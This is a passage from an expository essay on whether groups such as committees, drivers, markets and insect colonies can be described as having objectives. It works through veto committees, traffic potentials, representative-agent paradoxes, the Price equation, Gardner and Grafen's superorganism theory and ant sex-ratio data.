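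John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) analyses a committee of this kind choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds what else is on it. They change their order only if both agree. If we write the members' utilities as a pair, plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1) and a pizza with both is (1, 1). The committee accepts a change if neither number falls and at least one rises.

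From plain cheese, the committee will accept any of the other three. Once it has pepperoni it won't swap for mushroom, and once it has mushroom it won't swap for pepperoni. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent committee would swap back and forth for free. The committee never moves to a pizza it likes less, and nobody can trick it into paying for a series of swaps that ends with the pizza it started with. But if those two are the only toppings available, it keeps whichever it was offered first. If someone forcibly replaced its pepperoni with mushroom, it wouldn't swap back, so an experimenter looking for a single target that the committee returns to wouldn't find one.

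Wentworth argues that any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options can be represented as a committee of utility-maximisers who each have a veto. The number of members in the smallest such committee is the preferences' "order dimension", which is two in the pizza example. Because the order dimension depends on the pattern of choices rather than the number of actual members, a board of forty people split into the same two camps would still have an order dimension of two.

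His main example is a financial market. Traders make only the exchanges that suit them, so the market as a whole wastes nothing, but who ends up with the wealth depends on which trades happen, and those who gain won't give it back. Even if prices later return to their old level, the market may hold a different mix of assets, because the people who now have the money want different things from those who had it before.

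Wentworth later changed his mind about part of this. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and his co-author argue that the members of such a committee have a reason to trade away their vetoes until the committee has a complete ordering. They use themselves, John and David, as the example:

| Utility to | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
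| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes that. If they both gave up these vetoes, they could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

The contract's terms have to be right for both to gain. Suppose they expect 40 evenings when they have mushroom and are offered anchovy once, and 100 when they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni once. With the vetoes in place, David's utilities add up to 340 and John's to 180. If both gave up their vetoes, David's total would fall to 320, because he would lose anchovy too often. So they hold a draw when they sign the contract, which gives David a 40 per cent chance of losing his veto, while John gives up his for certain. On average they gain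 40 evenings of anchovy and lose 40, so the net change is 40 evenings of pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected total rises to 380 and John's to 220.

If David loses the draw, the pair will rank the pizzas in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Neither of them has that ranking. If he wins, the pair will treat pepperoni and anchovy as tied. Either way, the pair now behaves like a single chooser with a utility function.

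*Why Not Subagents?* presents this as a sketch rather than a full proof, and it lists several weaknesses. The members must expect the same offers, and the bargaining mustn't break down. They also ignore the future when they vote on a pizza but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. If they always looked ahead, John might accept the anchovy because he expected pepperoni to follow, provided that he trusted David not to veto the next step. The committee could then manage without a complete ordering. Some losses are also impossible to make up later, since a department that votes for its own abolition won't exist to receive what it was promised in return.

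The essay challenges economists who say that real markets have no single ordering. If they are right, it argues, someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. I think this shows that the place to look for incomplete orderings is in groups whose members can't enforce promises to each other. It doesn't show that most committees have already made such contracts.

### An objective that no driver has

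A group can also behave exactly as if it had a single objective even if no member has that objective and nobody has negotiated it. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, two roads lead from a suburb to a town. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. Wolitzky (2022), in *Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games*, describes the usual assumption that each driver chooses the route that minimises their own travel time, given what the others do.

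The narrow road is quicker until everybody is on it. Everybody therefore ends up on it, and every journey takes an hour. The average time for any split of the traffic is

x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1

which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers would then take half an hour and the others an hour, for an average of 45 minutes.

The drivers as a group are clearly not minimising the average time. What they do minimise is

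Φ(x) = x²/2 + (1 − x)

This function, which game theorists call a potential, falls from 1 when the narrow road is empty to 5/8 when half the drivers use it and 1/2 when all do. If a small share of drivers, dx, moves to the narrow road, Φ changes by (x − 1)dx, where x − 1 is the change in travel time for each driver who moves. Any move that saves a driver time therefore lowers Φ. The average time changes by (2x − 1)dx, because it also includes the delay to drivers already on the narrow road.

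A potential exists here because the time on a road depends only on how many drivers use it. With a finite number of drivers, we can calculate Φ by putting them on the roads one at a time and adding up how long each would take on joining. The total is the same whatever order they join in. When a driver switches roads, the total changes by that driver's new time minus their old one.

Now suppose a smuggler and a police patrol use the two roads. The patrol wants to be on the same road as the smuggler, and the smuggler wants to be on the other one. If both start on the wide road, the smuggler moves to the narrow one, the patrol follows, the smuggler moves back and the patrol follows again. This game has no potential function. Each move benefits the player who makes it, so a potential would have to fall four times, but it would also have to end at its starting value because both players are back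 on the wide road.

In Pigou's example, Φ predicts the traffic well even when conditions change. If the council improves the wide road so that it takes 48 minutes, or 0.8 hours, the potential becomes x²/2 + 0.8(1 − x), which is lowest at x = 0.8, where the traffic settles. The drivers as a group therefore seem to pass Kenton and colleagues' test, since they adapt when their actions have different effects. Suppose the council instead left the wide road as it was and charged drivers on the narrow road a toll that they consider as bad as x extra hours. The potential would then be x² + (1 − x), which is the same as the average time, and half the drivers would take each road. As a group they would be minimising average time, though each would still care only about their own costs.

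Φ does not measure how well off the drivers are. Without the toll or the improvement, closing the narrow road would raise Φ from 1/2 to 1, but every journey would still take an hour.

### The representative consumer

Economists who model a whole economy often treat its consumers as one "representative" individual whose choices match everyone's total purchases. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this is unjustified even if every real consumer is maximising utility, and that it usually leads to misleading conclusions. For example, the representative can prefer a situation that every real consumer thinks is worse. Michael Jerison, James Dow and Sérgio Werlang, among others, have studied this conflict.

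It can happen with only two consumers, two goods and three months. Ann and Ben have the same income as each other and spend all of it on rice and beans:

| | Price of rice, beans | Income each | Ann buys (rice, beans) | Ben buys (rice, beans) | Total (rice, beans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1, 2 | 26 | 16, 5 | 10, 8 | 26, 13 |
| April | 1, 1 | 20 | 3, 17 | 8, 12 | 11, 29 |
| May | 2, 1 | 26 | 5, 16 | 6, 14 | 11, 30 |

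Suppose Ann likes her March basket best, then May's, then April's, while Ben likes his April basket best, then March's, then May's. Their purchases are consistent with these rankings, since neither ever passed up an affordable basket they liked better. Both were better off in March than in May.

An economist who sees only the totals would conclude the opposite. The May total is the April total plus one more portion of beans, so the representative prefers May to April. The March total would have cost 39 at April's prices, and the two had 40 between them, so the representative could have bought it but chose the April total instead. The representative therefore prefers April to March, and so May to March.

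The mistake comes from treating two people's choices as one person's. In April, Ben could have afforded his March basket and passed it up, but Ann couldn't afford hers. In May, Ann could have afforded her April basket, but Ben couldn't afford his. The totals are consistent, so the economist couldn't tell from them that a policy of restoring May's conditions instead of March's would harm both consumers.

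In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv require a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the population's, not just one whose choices match the totals. They find that this strongly restricts people's utility functions, which must, among other things, be linear in what each person receives. This would rule out the common assumption that an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many.

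Even a representative household that fits the data may have strange tastes. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy of varied people who had imperfect access to capital markets and couldn't divide up their labour as they liked. They asked what single household would make the same choices as the whole economy. Its utility had to be unstable, or else non-concave, meaning that over some range each extra unit of something was worth more than the last. Economists often get the same odd result from American data. It may only be a result of adding up different people, but it could easily be mistaken for a change in their tastes.

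### When a group does have an ordering

A particular group may still have an objective despite these results. Arrow's theorem and List and Pettit's theorem apply to methods that have to work for every possible combination of views, while a real board has only one combination at a time. If its members' views are similar enough, majority voting will produce a consistent ranking of the options.

Majority voting can rank a group's options consistently even when its members disagree about what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result that Duncan Black published in 1948. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting ranks the options consistently, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Three governors who want 10, 20 and 30 new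 beds will settle on 20, whatever order the chair puts the votes in. The encyclopedia also cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the pattern Black assumed.

List and Pettit give a similar condition for judgements. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority's judgements will then be exactly those of the person in the middle. The group's views do then belong to one of its members, though that person may have no special influence over the group.

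The results show that we can't work out a group's goal from its members' goals alone. Even if all three governors told us honestly how they wanted to spend the legacy, we wouldn't know whether the hospital would buy an ambulance, beds or a clinic until we had seen the chair's agenda. We also can't assume that members share or benefit from an objective just because it predicts the group's behaviour, since Φ predicts the traffic even though the drivers only want to get to town.

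## When natural selection works as if a group had a goal

If an ant colony has an objective, it came from natural selection, not from a charter or a vote. No ant needs to have that objective, just as no driver in Pigou's example wants to minimise Φ. Whether selection can give a group an objective depends partly on what selection increases.

### What evolution might be maximising

*Evolution is an observation, not a process*, a 2024 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, considers several things evolution might optimise for. If evolution maximised the number of living individuals, chickens, at over 30 billion, would rank above the 8 billion humans. Ants number about 20 quadrillion, but they belong to thousands of species with different genomes. If evolution maximised genome size, a microscopic water flea would rank above humans, since it has about a quarter more genes. Power over the environment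 would put humans first, but it is hard to find the step at which evolution selects for power. The dialogue concludes that evolution doesn't optimise anything. A commenter replied that evolution has no single permanent objective but does seem to optimise for one that changes slowly, and the author partly agreed.

All these answers compare species, but selection mostly works on differences within a population. Biologists usually discuss four other quantities. The frequency of a gene variant is its share of all copies of that gene in the population. An individual's fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring. Its inclusive fitness is its effect on its own reproduction and that of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness. The fourth is the growth of the whole population.

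Selection at different levels can work in opposite directions. Some house mice carry a stretch of chromosome, the t haplotype, that gets into far more than half of a male carrier's sperm. Selection among sperm therefore favours it and it spreads, even though selection among mice works against it because males with two copies are often sterile. In 1960 Richard Lewontin and Leslie Dunn suggested that selection among groups also keeps it rarer than it would otherwise be, because small groups sometimes die out when all their males are sterile.

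The traits that selection favours also change with the environment. Peter and Rosemary Grant studied finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. In the drought of 1977, when mostly large, hard seeds were left, birds with deep beaks survived better. After the heavy rains of 1983, small seeds were plentiful and birds with smaller beaks did better. Even if we describe the objective as reproduction throughout, we need a record of the rainfall to know which beaks to expect.

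In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a "fundamental theorem" of natural selection that seems to offer a general answer. In its textbook form, the rise in mean fitness over one generation equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean:

Δw̄ = Var(w) ÷ w̄

Suppose half of a population has two offspring each, half has four, and offspring are exactly like their parents. Two-thirds of the next generation are then of the more fertile type, so the mean number of offspring rises from 3 to 3⅓. This increase equals the variance in offspring number (1) divided by the original mean (3). *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives this rule for a model in which each genotype has a constant fitness. Without mutation, mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising when only the fittest genotype from the original population is left. That genotype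 may be far from the best possible one. With mutation, mean fitness can fall.

Average fitness can also fall if an individual's fitness depends on what the others are like. In a forest, taller trees shade their neighbours and leave more seeds, so selection favours height. Once all the trees are tall, each gets about as much light as before but has to put more of its growth into its trunk, and the average tree may leave fewer seeds than its short ancestors did. The population geneticist George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher's claim was narrower than the textbook version. It covered only the direct effect of selection in a fixed environment, and Fisher counted effects such as shade from neighbours as part of the environment. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that selection makes populations grow or flourish.

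### Organisms that execute adaptations

Organisms may not be trying to raise their own fitness, even if selection has raised it for thousands of generations. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. His main example is the human taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago calories were scarce, and people who liked sweet and fatty food left more descendants. Calories are now plentiful, but people still like these foods, even though someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would refuse a cookie unless they were starving.

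The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* argues that if our taste buds were trying to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, so taste buds fail Kenton and colleagues' test in the same way as the thermostat did. The taste buds together with the selection that produced them might pass, but only over many generations.

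Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a screwdriver. The screwdriver's shape is in the screwdriver, but its designer's intention, its effects and its owner's plans for it are not. The same distinction applies to groups. Army ants that lose their colony's trail sometimes walk in a circle until they die of exhaustion, because each ant follows the one in front. This rule normally keeps a raid together. It exists because it helped ancestral colonies reproduce, but the ants contain only the rule, not the reason it evolved.

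In ancestral conditions, organisms that execute adaptations behave much as fitness maximisers would, so one could say that executing adaptations is simply how organisms maximise fitness. But in new conditions, the rule they follow is a better guide to their behaviour. Someone who assumed that the colony was maximising its reproduction would wrongly expect the circling ants to break away.

### The rise, fall and return of group selection

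Darwin had two explanations for self-sacrifice. In 1859 he suggested that the fertile relatives of sterile worker insects could pass on the workers' traits. In 1871 he suggested that groups with more self-sacrificing members might do better than other groups. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler called insect colonies "superorganisms" in 1911, because their members seemed to work as a unit. In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their own breeding so that their group doesn't exhaust its food.

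The biologist George Williams attacked this kind of explanation in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), arguing that a trait that benefits a group need not have evolved for that reason. Earthworms improve the soil, for example, but their guts evolved to feed the worms. He distinguished a herd of fleet deer, in which each deer evolved to be fast for its own benefit, from a fleet herd of deer, in which speed evolved for the benefit of the herd. W. D. Hamilton had meanwhile developed Darwin's first suggestion into the theory of inclusive fitness, which explained much self-sacrifice without appealing to the good of the group. Wenseleers (2009) adds in *The Superorganism Revisited* that the idea of the superorganism lost favour in the 1970s and 1980s, when biologists found that workers often manipulate the colony's reproduction to their own advantage.

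The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober led the revival of group selection. In *Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral sciences*, Wilson and Sober (1994) argued that critics had paid too much attention to genes, the things that selection copies, and that the important question was whether groups could be "vehicles" of selection, as individual organisms are. Biologists could by then also separate selection among groups from selection within them, using a method Price had published in 1972.

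### The Price equation

Suppose one group of ten animals has eight altruists and another group of ten has two. Each animal has five offspring, plus five times the fraction of altruists in its group, minus one if it is an altruist. Altruists' offspring are altruists, and other animals' offspring are not.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists before | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
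| Offspring per altruist | 8 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 9 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Altruists among all offspring | 64 of 82 | 10 of 58 | 74 of 140 |
| Share of altruists before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of altruists after | 78% | 17% | 52.9% |

Altruists lose ground in both groups but gain ground overall, because the group with more altruists has more offspring. For groups of equal size, the Price equation divides the change like this:

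w̄Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + average over groups of Cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

The mean number of offspring in group i is wᵢ, and the group's share of altruists is pᵢ. Member j of that group has wᵢⱼ offspring, and pᵢⱼ is 1 if that member is an altruist and 0 otherwise. The overall mean number of offspring, w̄, is 7, and Δp is the change in the overall share of altruists. A covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, so it is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together.

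The groups' mean numbers of offspring are 8.2 and 5.8, each 1.2 from the overall mean of 7, and their shares of altruists are each 0.3 from one half. The first term is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Inside each group the covariance is −0.16, because altruists have one fewer offspring than non-altruists. Dividing both figures by the overall mean gives a between-group effect of +0.051 and a within-group effect of −0.023. They add up to +0.029, which is the rise in the share of altruists from 50% to 52.9%.

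Inclusive fitness gives the same answer from the individual's side. One extra altruist raises its group's share by a tenth, which gives every member half an offspring more. The altruist gives up one offspring and gets half of one back, so its net cost is 0.5, while the other nine members gain 4.5 between them. Hamilton's rule says that the trait spreads if relatedness times the benefit to others exceeds the cost. Relatedness here means how much more likely an altruist is than a non-altruist to have altruists as companions. On average, 64% of an altruist's companions are altruists, compared with 36% of a non-altruist's, so relatedness is about 0.29. Relatedness times the benefit is therefore about 1.3, well above the cost of 0.5, so the trait spreads.

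The result depends on how the animals form groups. If the offspring mixed and formed new groups at random, altruists and non-altruists would have similar companions on average. Each altruist would then be half an offspring worse off, and altruism would decline. If the two groups never mixed, the share of altruists in each would fall every generation until almost none were left. Altruism lasts only if altruists keep ending up together, for example because relatives live near one another.

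The Price equation applies to more than genes. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies it to institutions, and uses this form because it presumes nothing about causes. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends it to computer methods that split a population of candidate solutions into groups, or replace a weak candidate with a copy of a strong one. But the equation fits anything that varies and gets copied, so we can't tell from it alone whether a group has an objective.

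### Gardner and Grafen's theory

*Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) sets out the conditions under which a group shaped by natural selection can be described as a maximising agent. Economists describe such an agent by its possible strategies, the strategy it uses and an objective that scores each strategy. Gardner and Grafen take the group as the agent, its phenotype (its observable traits) as its strategy and its expected reproduction as the objective. They say this choice of objective is largely arbitrary, but it follows earlier writers on superorganisms.

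To show that selection favours whatever scores highest on a group's objective, Gardner and Grafen require six links between that objective and changes in gene frequency. Describing the group as if it had an objective is not enough. A group is optimal if no other possible phenotype would give it more expected offspring.

| Link | Clonal groups | Competition fully repressed | General case |
|---|---|---|---|
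| 1. If all groups are optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | yes | yes | no |
| 2. If all groups are optimal, selection favours no rare new variant | yes | yes | no |
| 3. If all groups are equally suboptimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | yes | yes | no |
| 4. If all groups are equally suboptimal, selection would favour some rare new variant | yes | no | no |
| 5. If groups differ in how well they do, each gene's expected change equals its covariance with group fitness | yes | yes | no |
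| 6. If no gene is expected to change and selection would favour no rare variant, all groups are optimal | yes | no | no |

The altruists show why competition within groups matters. Suppose every group consists of ten altruists, so that each animal has nine offspring, the highest average a group in this example can reach. A selfish mutant then appears in one group. It has 9.5 offspring, and its companions have 8.5 each. The group's average falls to 8.6, but the mutant does better than the average animal, so selfishness spreads. Link 2 fails, and an observer who expected the population to evolve towards what is best for the group would be wrong.

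If groups are clonal, all the members of each group are genetically identical, so the selfish type fills whole groups. Members of those groups have only five offspring each, and the type dies out. If groups are mixed but something gives every member an equal expected share of the group's offspring, the mutant gets 8.6 offspring instead of 9.5 and also loses out. In both cases, a gene can spread only by being in groups that do well.

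Links 4 and 6 fail under repression because a better group may need a combination of types. Suppose a group would do better with one member each of two new types, C and D, but neither helps without the other. While both are rare, they will hardly ever be in the same group, so the population can stay at a state that is stable but not the best. In a clonal group, one genotype determines what the whole group is like, so the population can't get stuck in this way.

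Gardner and Grafen call their model a best case. It leaves out mutation and genes that bias their own transmission into sperm or eggs. Groups in the model affect one another only by competing for a fixed total number of places, so it doesn't cover colonies that raid each other. It also assumes no selection within groups. No real species fits that assumption perfectly, but they note that the same is true of the assumptions behind the theory of individual adaptation. They think it is reasonable to treat a group as an agent if internal selection hardly affects its traits. Some species may meet that condition, but most clearly don't.

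### Group selection, group adaptation and policing

Gardner and Grafen define group selection as the between-group term in the Price equation. That term was positive in the two groups of ten, so group selection occurred. A group adaptation is a trait that selection has shaped as if to maximise the group's reproduction. Altruism doesn't qualify in this example because selection within the groups was acting against it. A trait isn't a group adaptation just because it happens to benefit the group, and a group adaptation can be far from optimal if selection hasn't had long enough to improve it.

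The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* finds four questions behind disputes about the "unit of selection". Gardner and Grafen distinguish two of them, which things differ in reproductive success and which things have adaptations. They make a similar distinction for individuals, where selection favours those with more offspring but produces traits that work as if to maximise inclusive fitness.

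They also conclude that sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a colony to be a superorganism. A clonal group can be one even if all its members breed, and sterile workers may still have conflicts with their queen over the colony's sex ratio.

Gardner and Grafen's most disputed conclusion is that policing, in which members of a group stop one another from breeding or cheating, is a cause of group adaptation, not an example of it. Honeybee workers police one another, which removes most competition inside the hive. Selection can shape traits for the good of the group only once something has suppressed competition inside it, so the group's good can't explain how that suppression first evolved. Gardner and Grafen explain worker policing by the fact that it raises the inclusive fitness of the individual workers who do it.

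Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), reply that this confuses group selection with superorganisms. Groups can differ in fitness long before any of them is a superorganism. If punishing cheats harms the punisher but benefits the group, selection among groups can make punishment universal, and Sober and Wilson would then call it a group adaptation. They seem right that group selection can come before superorganisms. Gardner and Grafen can still say that the first policing evolved while members were competing, so the group's reproduction wasn't yet a reliable guide to what selection would favour. Even on Gardner and Grafen's definition, a later improvement in policing might count as a group adaptation if it evolved after competition within the group had almost disappeared.

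### Wilson and Sober's graded view

Wilson and Sober think that groups can be superorganisms to a greater or lesser degree. They compare what evolves with the group optimum, which would evolve if selection acted only among groups, and the individual optimum, which would evolve if it acted only within groups. For altruism, the group optimum is a population of all altruists, and the individual optimum is a population with none. If altruism becomes nearly universal, it is a group adaptation, even if some selection within groups continued throughout. If altruists settle at about half the population, the result is a compromise, and they leave open what to call it.

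Sober and Wilson also accuse Gardner and Grafen of a double standard. Gardner and Grafen always count individuals as units of adaptation, because selection always favours the trait with the higher inclusive fitness, but they count groups only in special cases. Sober and Wilson imagine two types that have equal numbers of offspring when they live in the same group, while groups with more of the first type do better. The first type takes over purely through selection among groups, yet it would count as an individual adaptation under Gardner and Grafen's theory. That classification violates what Sober and Wilson call Williams' Principle, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level.

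Gardner and Grafen had already objected that the graded view misdescribes the individual end of the scale. On that view, an individual's adaptations serve to beat the other members of its group, but under inclusive fitness theory they also serve its relatives, however strong group selection is. Gardner and Grafen suggest that somebody might find a different objective for groups, an "inclusive fitness for groups", that predicts evolution even when members compete.

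Both sides agree about which type spreads in these examples, so much of the dispute is about what "adaptation" means. Someone who wants to predict a colony's traits by asking what would help it reproduce needs something close to Gardner and Grafen's six links. Sober and Wilson's two extremes are more useful for saying which level of selection had more influence.

Measuring where a group lies between the extremes is difficult. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) calls for a measure of how far the interests of the whole group determine each member's traits. That would require a figure for the group's own fitness, which in turn requires a rule for deciding which earlier groups are its parents. Parents are easy to identify if a colony splits in two, but much harder if migrants from five groups form a sixth. The paper suggests choosing the rule that makes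 groups resemble their parents most.

### A fast herd or a herd of fast zebras

Suppose one herd of ten zebras has eight fast runners and another herd of ten has two. Slow zebras have five offspring each and fast ones have six, whatever the rest of the herd is like. As with Williams's herd of fleet deer, no group-level process is involved, but the Price equation still attributes 36% of the increase in fast zebras to selection between herds because one herd started with more of them.

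Sober and Wilson reply that the herds aren't groups in the relevant sense, because one zebra's speed doesn't affect another's fitness. An alternative is contextual analysis, a statistical method that separately estimates the effects of an individual's own type and its group's composition. For the zebras, the group effect is zero. For the altruists, the group effect is +0.064 and the individual effect is −0.036, where the Price equation gave +0.051 and −0.023. Both pairs add up to +0.029.

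Contextual analysis has its own problem, which is that it can indicate group selection even when all the groups are equally fit. If every herd has room to raise only 50 foals, for example, the herds are equally fit, but a fast zebra does better among slow companions, and the method counts this as group selection. Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, argues that in some cases there is no definite answer to how much of the change was due to group selection.

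Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, are sympathetic to Gardner and Grafen but find an ambiguity in the links. "No gene is expected to change" could refer only to genes that actually vary in the population, or to any possible genetic difference. Suppose that in a clonal group the members nearest the food have more offspring. Their genes are identical to everyone else's, so no actual gene becomes more common. But a gene found only in those members would have become more common, so links 1 and 3 fail on the wider reading. The links then hold only if all the members of each group have equal fitness.

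The narrower reading favours clonal groups. Suppose that competition within groups is fully repressed, and that groups with two members of type A and two of type B do better than groups of four As or four Bs, which do equally well. The groups differ in fitness, but neither type becomes more common, so link 5 fails. Okasha and Paternotte don't say which reading is better. They also doubt that link 4 is a special weakness of mixed groups, because Grafen's theory of individuals assumes that mutation can produce any phenotype, even one that needs several mutations at once.

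They also object that the links can hold for the wrong reason. A clonal group of aphids that ignore each other can meet all six conditions, but Williams would have denied that it had any group adaptations. As a further test, Okasha and Paternotte propose imagining that the genes of a few members are changed so that the group is no longer uniform. If each changed aphid's fitness then depends only on its own genes, the group was just a collection of well-adapted individuals, but if fitnesses stay equal within the group, some mechanism must be keeping them equal.

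### Whether selection maximises inclusive fitness

Gardner and Grafen recommend that biologists treat social adaptations as belonging to individuals, who act as if trying to maximise inclusive fitness. Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and Edward O. Wilson deny that selection has any such general objective. In *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (2013), they argue that inclusive fitness requires an individual's fitness to be a sum of separate effects, one from each animal's behaviour, and that this is usually false.

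The altruists meet this requirement, since each one always adds half an offspring to every member's total. Suppose instead that their work has no effect until a group has six altruists, and then gives every member five extra offspring. Only the sixth altruist makes a difference, so an altruist's effect on others now depends on how many other altruists there are.

Defenders can use regression, a statistical method for fitting a straight line to data, to estimate an average effect. Allen, Nowak and Wilson reply that this average can mislead. They imagine an animal that seeks out successful partners but does nothing for them. Because its partners have many offspring, a researcher using regression would conclude that the animal helps them.

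Nowak and Wilson had made a related attack with Corina Tarnita in 2010. The following year, 137 researchers signed a reply arguing that inclusive fitness theory is as general as natural selection itself and listing subjects on which it had made successful predictions, including sex ratios. Gardner and Grafen likewise regard such evidence as the theory's ultimate validation. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (2015), Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha found that the two sides were often defending and attacking different versions of Hamilton's rule. One version uses regression and is true in almost any population. Another assumes that the effects of behaviour on fitness add up, which is a reasonable approximation when a mutation changes behaviour only slightly.

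The version that is almost always true accounts for change after it has happened. To predict behaviour from inclusive fitness, we must know an animal's effect on others in advance. With the six-altruist threshold, that effect changes as altruists become more common, so there may be no fixed quantity for selection to maximise, even for individuals.

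## Sex ratios in insect colonies and whose interests they serve

The sex ratio of an ant colony's offspring helps biologists decide whose interests shaped the colony's behaviour, because queens and workers would do best with different ratios. A full food store is no help, since it benefits the queen, her workers and the colony as a whole. To measure the sex ratio, a biologist can dig up a nest, then count and weigh the young males and young queens.

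In ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones. A male therefore has no father, and each of his sperm carries all his genes. In *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, Trivers and Hare (1976) combined these facts with inclusive fitness theory to predict how much a colony should invest in each sex.

### Why workers and queens favour different ratios

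Suppose the queen has mated with one male. Half of a worker's genes come from her father, and all her sisters have these. The other half come from the queen, and a sister has an even chance of sharing each of them. Relatedness between sisters is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A brother has none of the father's genes and an even chance of sharing each of the queen's, so a worker's relatedness to him is only 1/4. The queen's relatedness to both her daughters and her sons is 1/2.

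If the whole population invests equally in the two sexes, a gram of male passes on as many genes as a gram of young queen. A worker then gains three times as much by feeding a sister as by feeding a brother, because her relatedness is 3/4 to sisters and 1/4 to brothers. Genes that make workers favour sisters will therefore spread. As males become scarcer, each of them gets more mates. Once the population invests three times as much in females, a gram of male passes on three times as many genes as a gram of female. This cancels the difference in relatedness (3/4 × 1 = 1/4 × 3), so workers no longer gain by shifting food in either direction. The same reasoning for the queen gives a balance at 1:1. Saying that workers "favour" 3:1 means only that selection on genes that act in workers would stop shifting the ratio there.

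The queen decides which eggs to fertilise, but the workers feed the young and can starve or kill them. Trivers and Hare thought that a single queen could hardly overrule hundreds of workers, so they expected ant colonies to come close to 3:1.

### The ant data

They collected counts for 21 ant species that have one queen per nest, and multiplied the number of females per male by the ratio of their dry weights. Every species invested more in females. The geometric mean was 3.45:1, and the range was 1.57:1 to 8.88:1.

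Dry weight probably overstates the resources needed to raise females. Measurements of energy use in one species, *Tetramorium caespitum*, suggested that its females needed only about three-quarters of the resources their weight implied, which would lower its ratio from 2.98 to 2.25. The same correction would reduce the average for all 21 species to about 2.6, still much closer to the workers' ratio than to the queen's.

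Slave-making ants steal young workers from other species' nests, and these slaves rear the slave-making queen's offspring. Because the slaves are unrelated to the young they feed, they gain nothing by favouring females, so the ratio should be the 1:1 that suits the queen. The two slave-making species with usable counts had a mean ratio of 1.00. One of them mostly enslaves *Leptothorax curvispinosus*, whose workers produce a ratio of about 3:1 in their own nests. Two species is a small sample, but it is hard to explain why the same kind of worker would rear such different broods unless relatedness matters.

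The other comparisons were less clear. Solitary bees and wasps have no workers, so they should invest equally, and in natural nests their mean was 1.07:1. But in artificial nests, which are holes researchers bore in wood, dry weights gave 1.92:1 for wasps and 2.11:1 for bees. When Trivers and Hare instead estimated costs from the size of the cells in which the young grew, the ratios were 1.39:1 and 1.28:1 respectively. Because dry weight put solitary wasps about halfway between 1:1 and 3:1, the exact figure for ants is somewhat uncertain.

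Edward O. Wilson and Martin Nowak proposed a rival explanation, discussed by Bourke (2015), in which the colony has something closer to an objective of its own. They hypothesise that selection favours equal numbers of males and young queens, so that few of them go unmated. Because queens are heavier, equal numbers would also mean greater investment in females. Bourke replies that selection on the sex ratio doesn't maximise the number of mated offspring, and that the proposed ratio isn't stable even for the queen. The older ant counts also fit the hypothesis poorly, since they range from 0.31 males per female in *Myrmica schencki* to 8.36 in *Prenolepis imparis*.

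### Mothers that share a patch

Richard Alexander and Paul Sherman made a more serious objection in 1977. If brothers compete with one another to mate with their own sisters, extra sons are wasted, so the queen as well as the workers should favour females. A female-biased nest would then not show that the workers, rather than the queen, controlled the sex ratio.

W. D. Hamilton had worked out this effect in 1967. In his model, n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on an isolated patch, such as a fruit or a dead insect. Their offspring mate there, and then the mated daughters fly off to find new patches. In the simplest case, which ignores the peculiar inheritance of wasps, each mother does best if the male share of her offspring is

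(n − 1) ÷ 2n

The predicted proportion of sons is 1/4 for two mothers and approaches 1/2 as the number of mothers grows. For one mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

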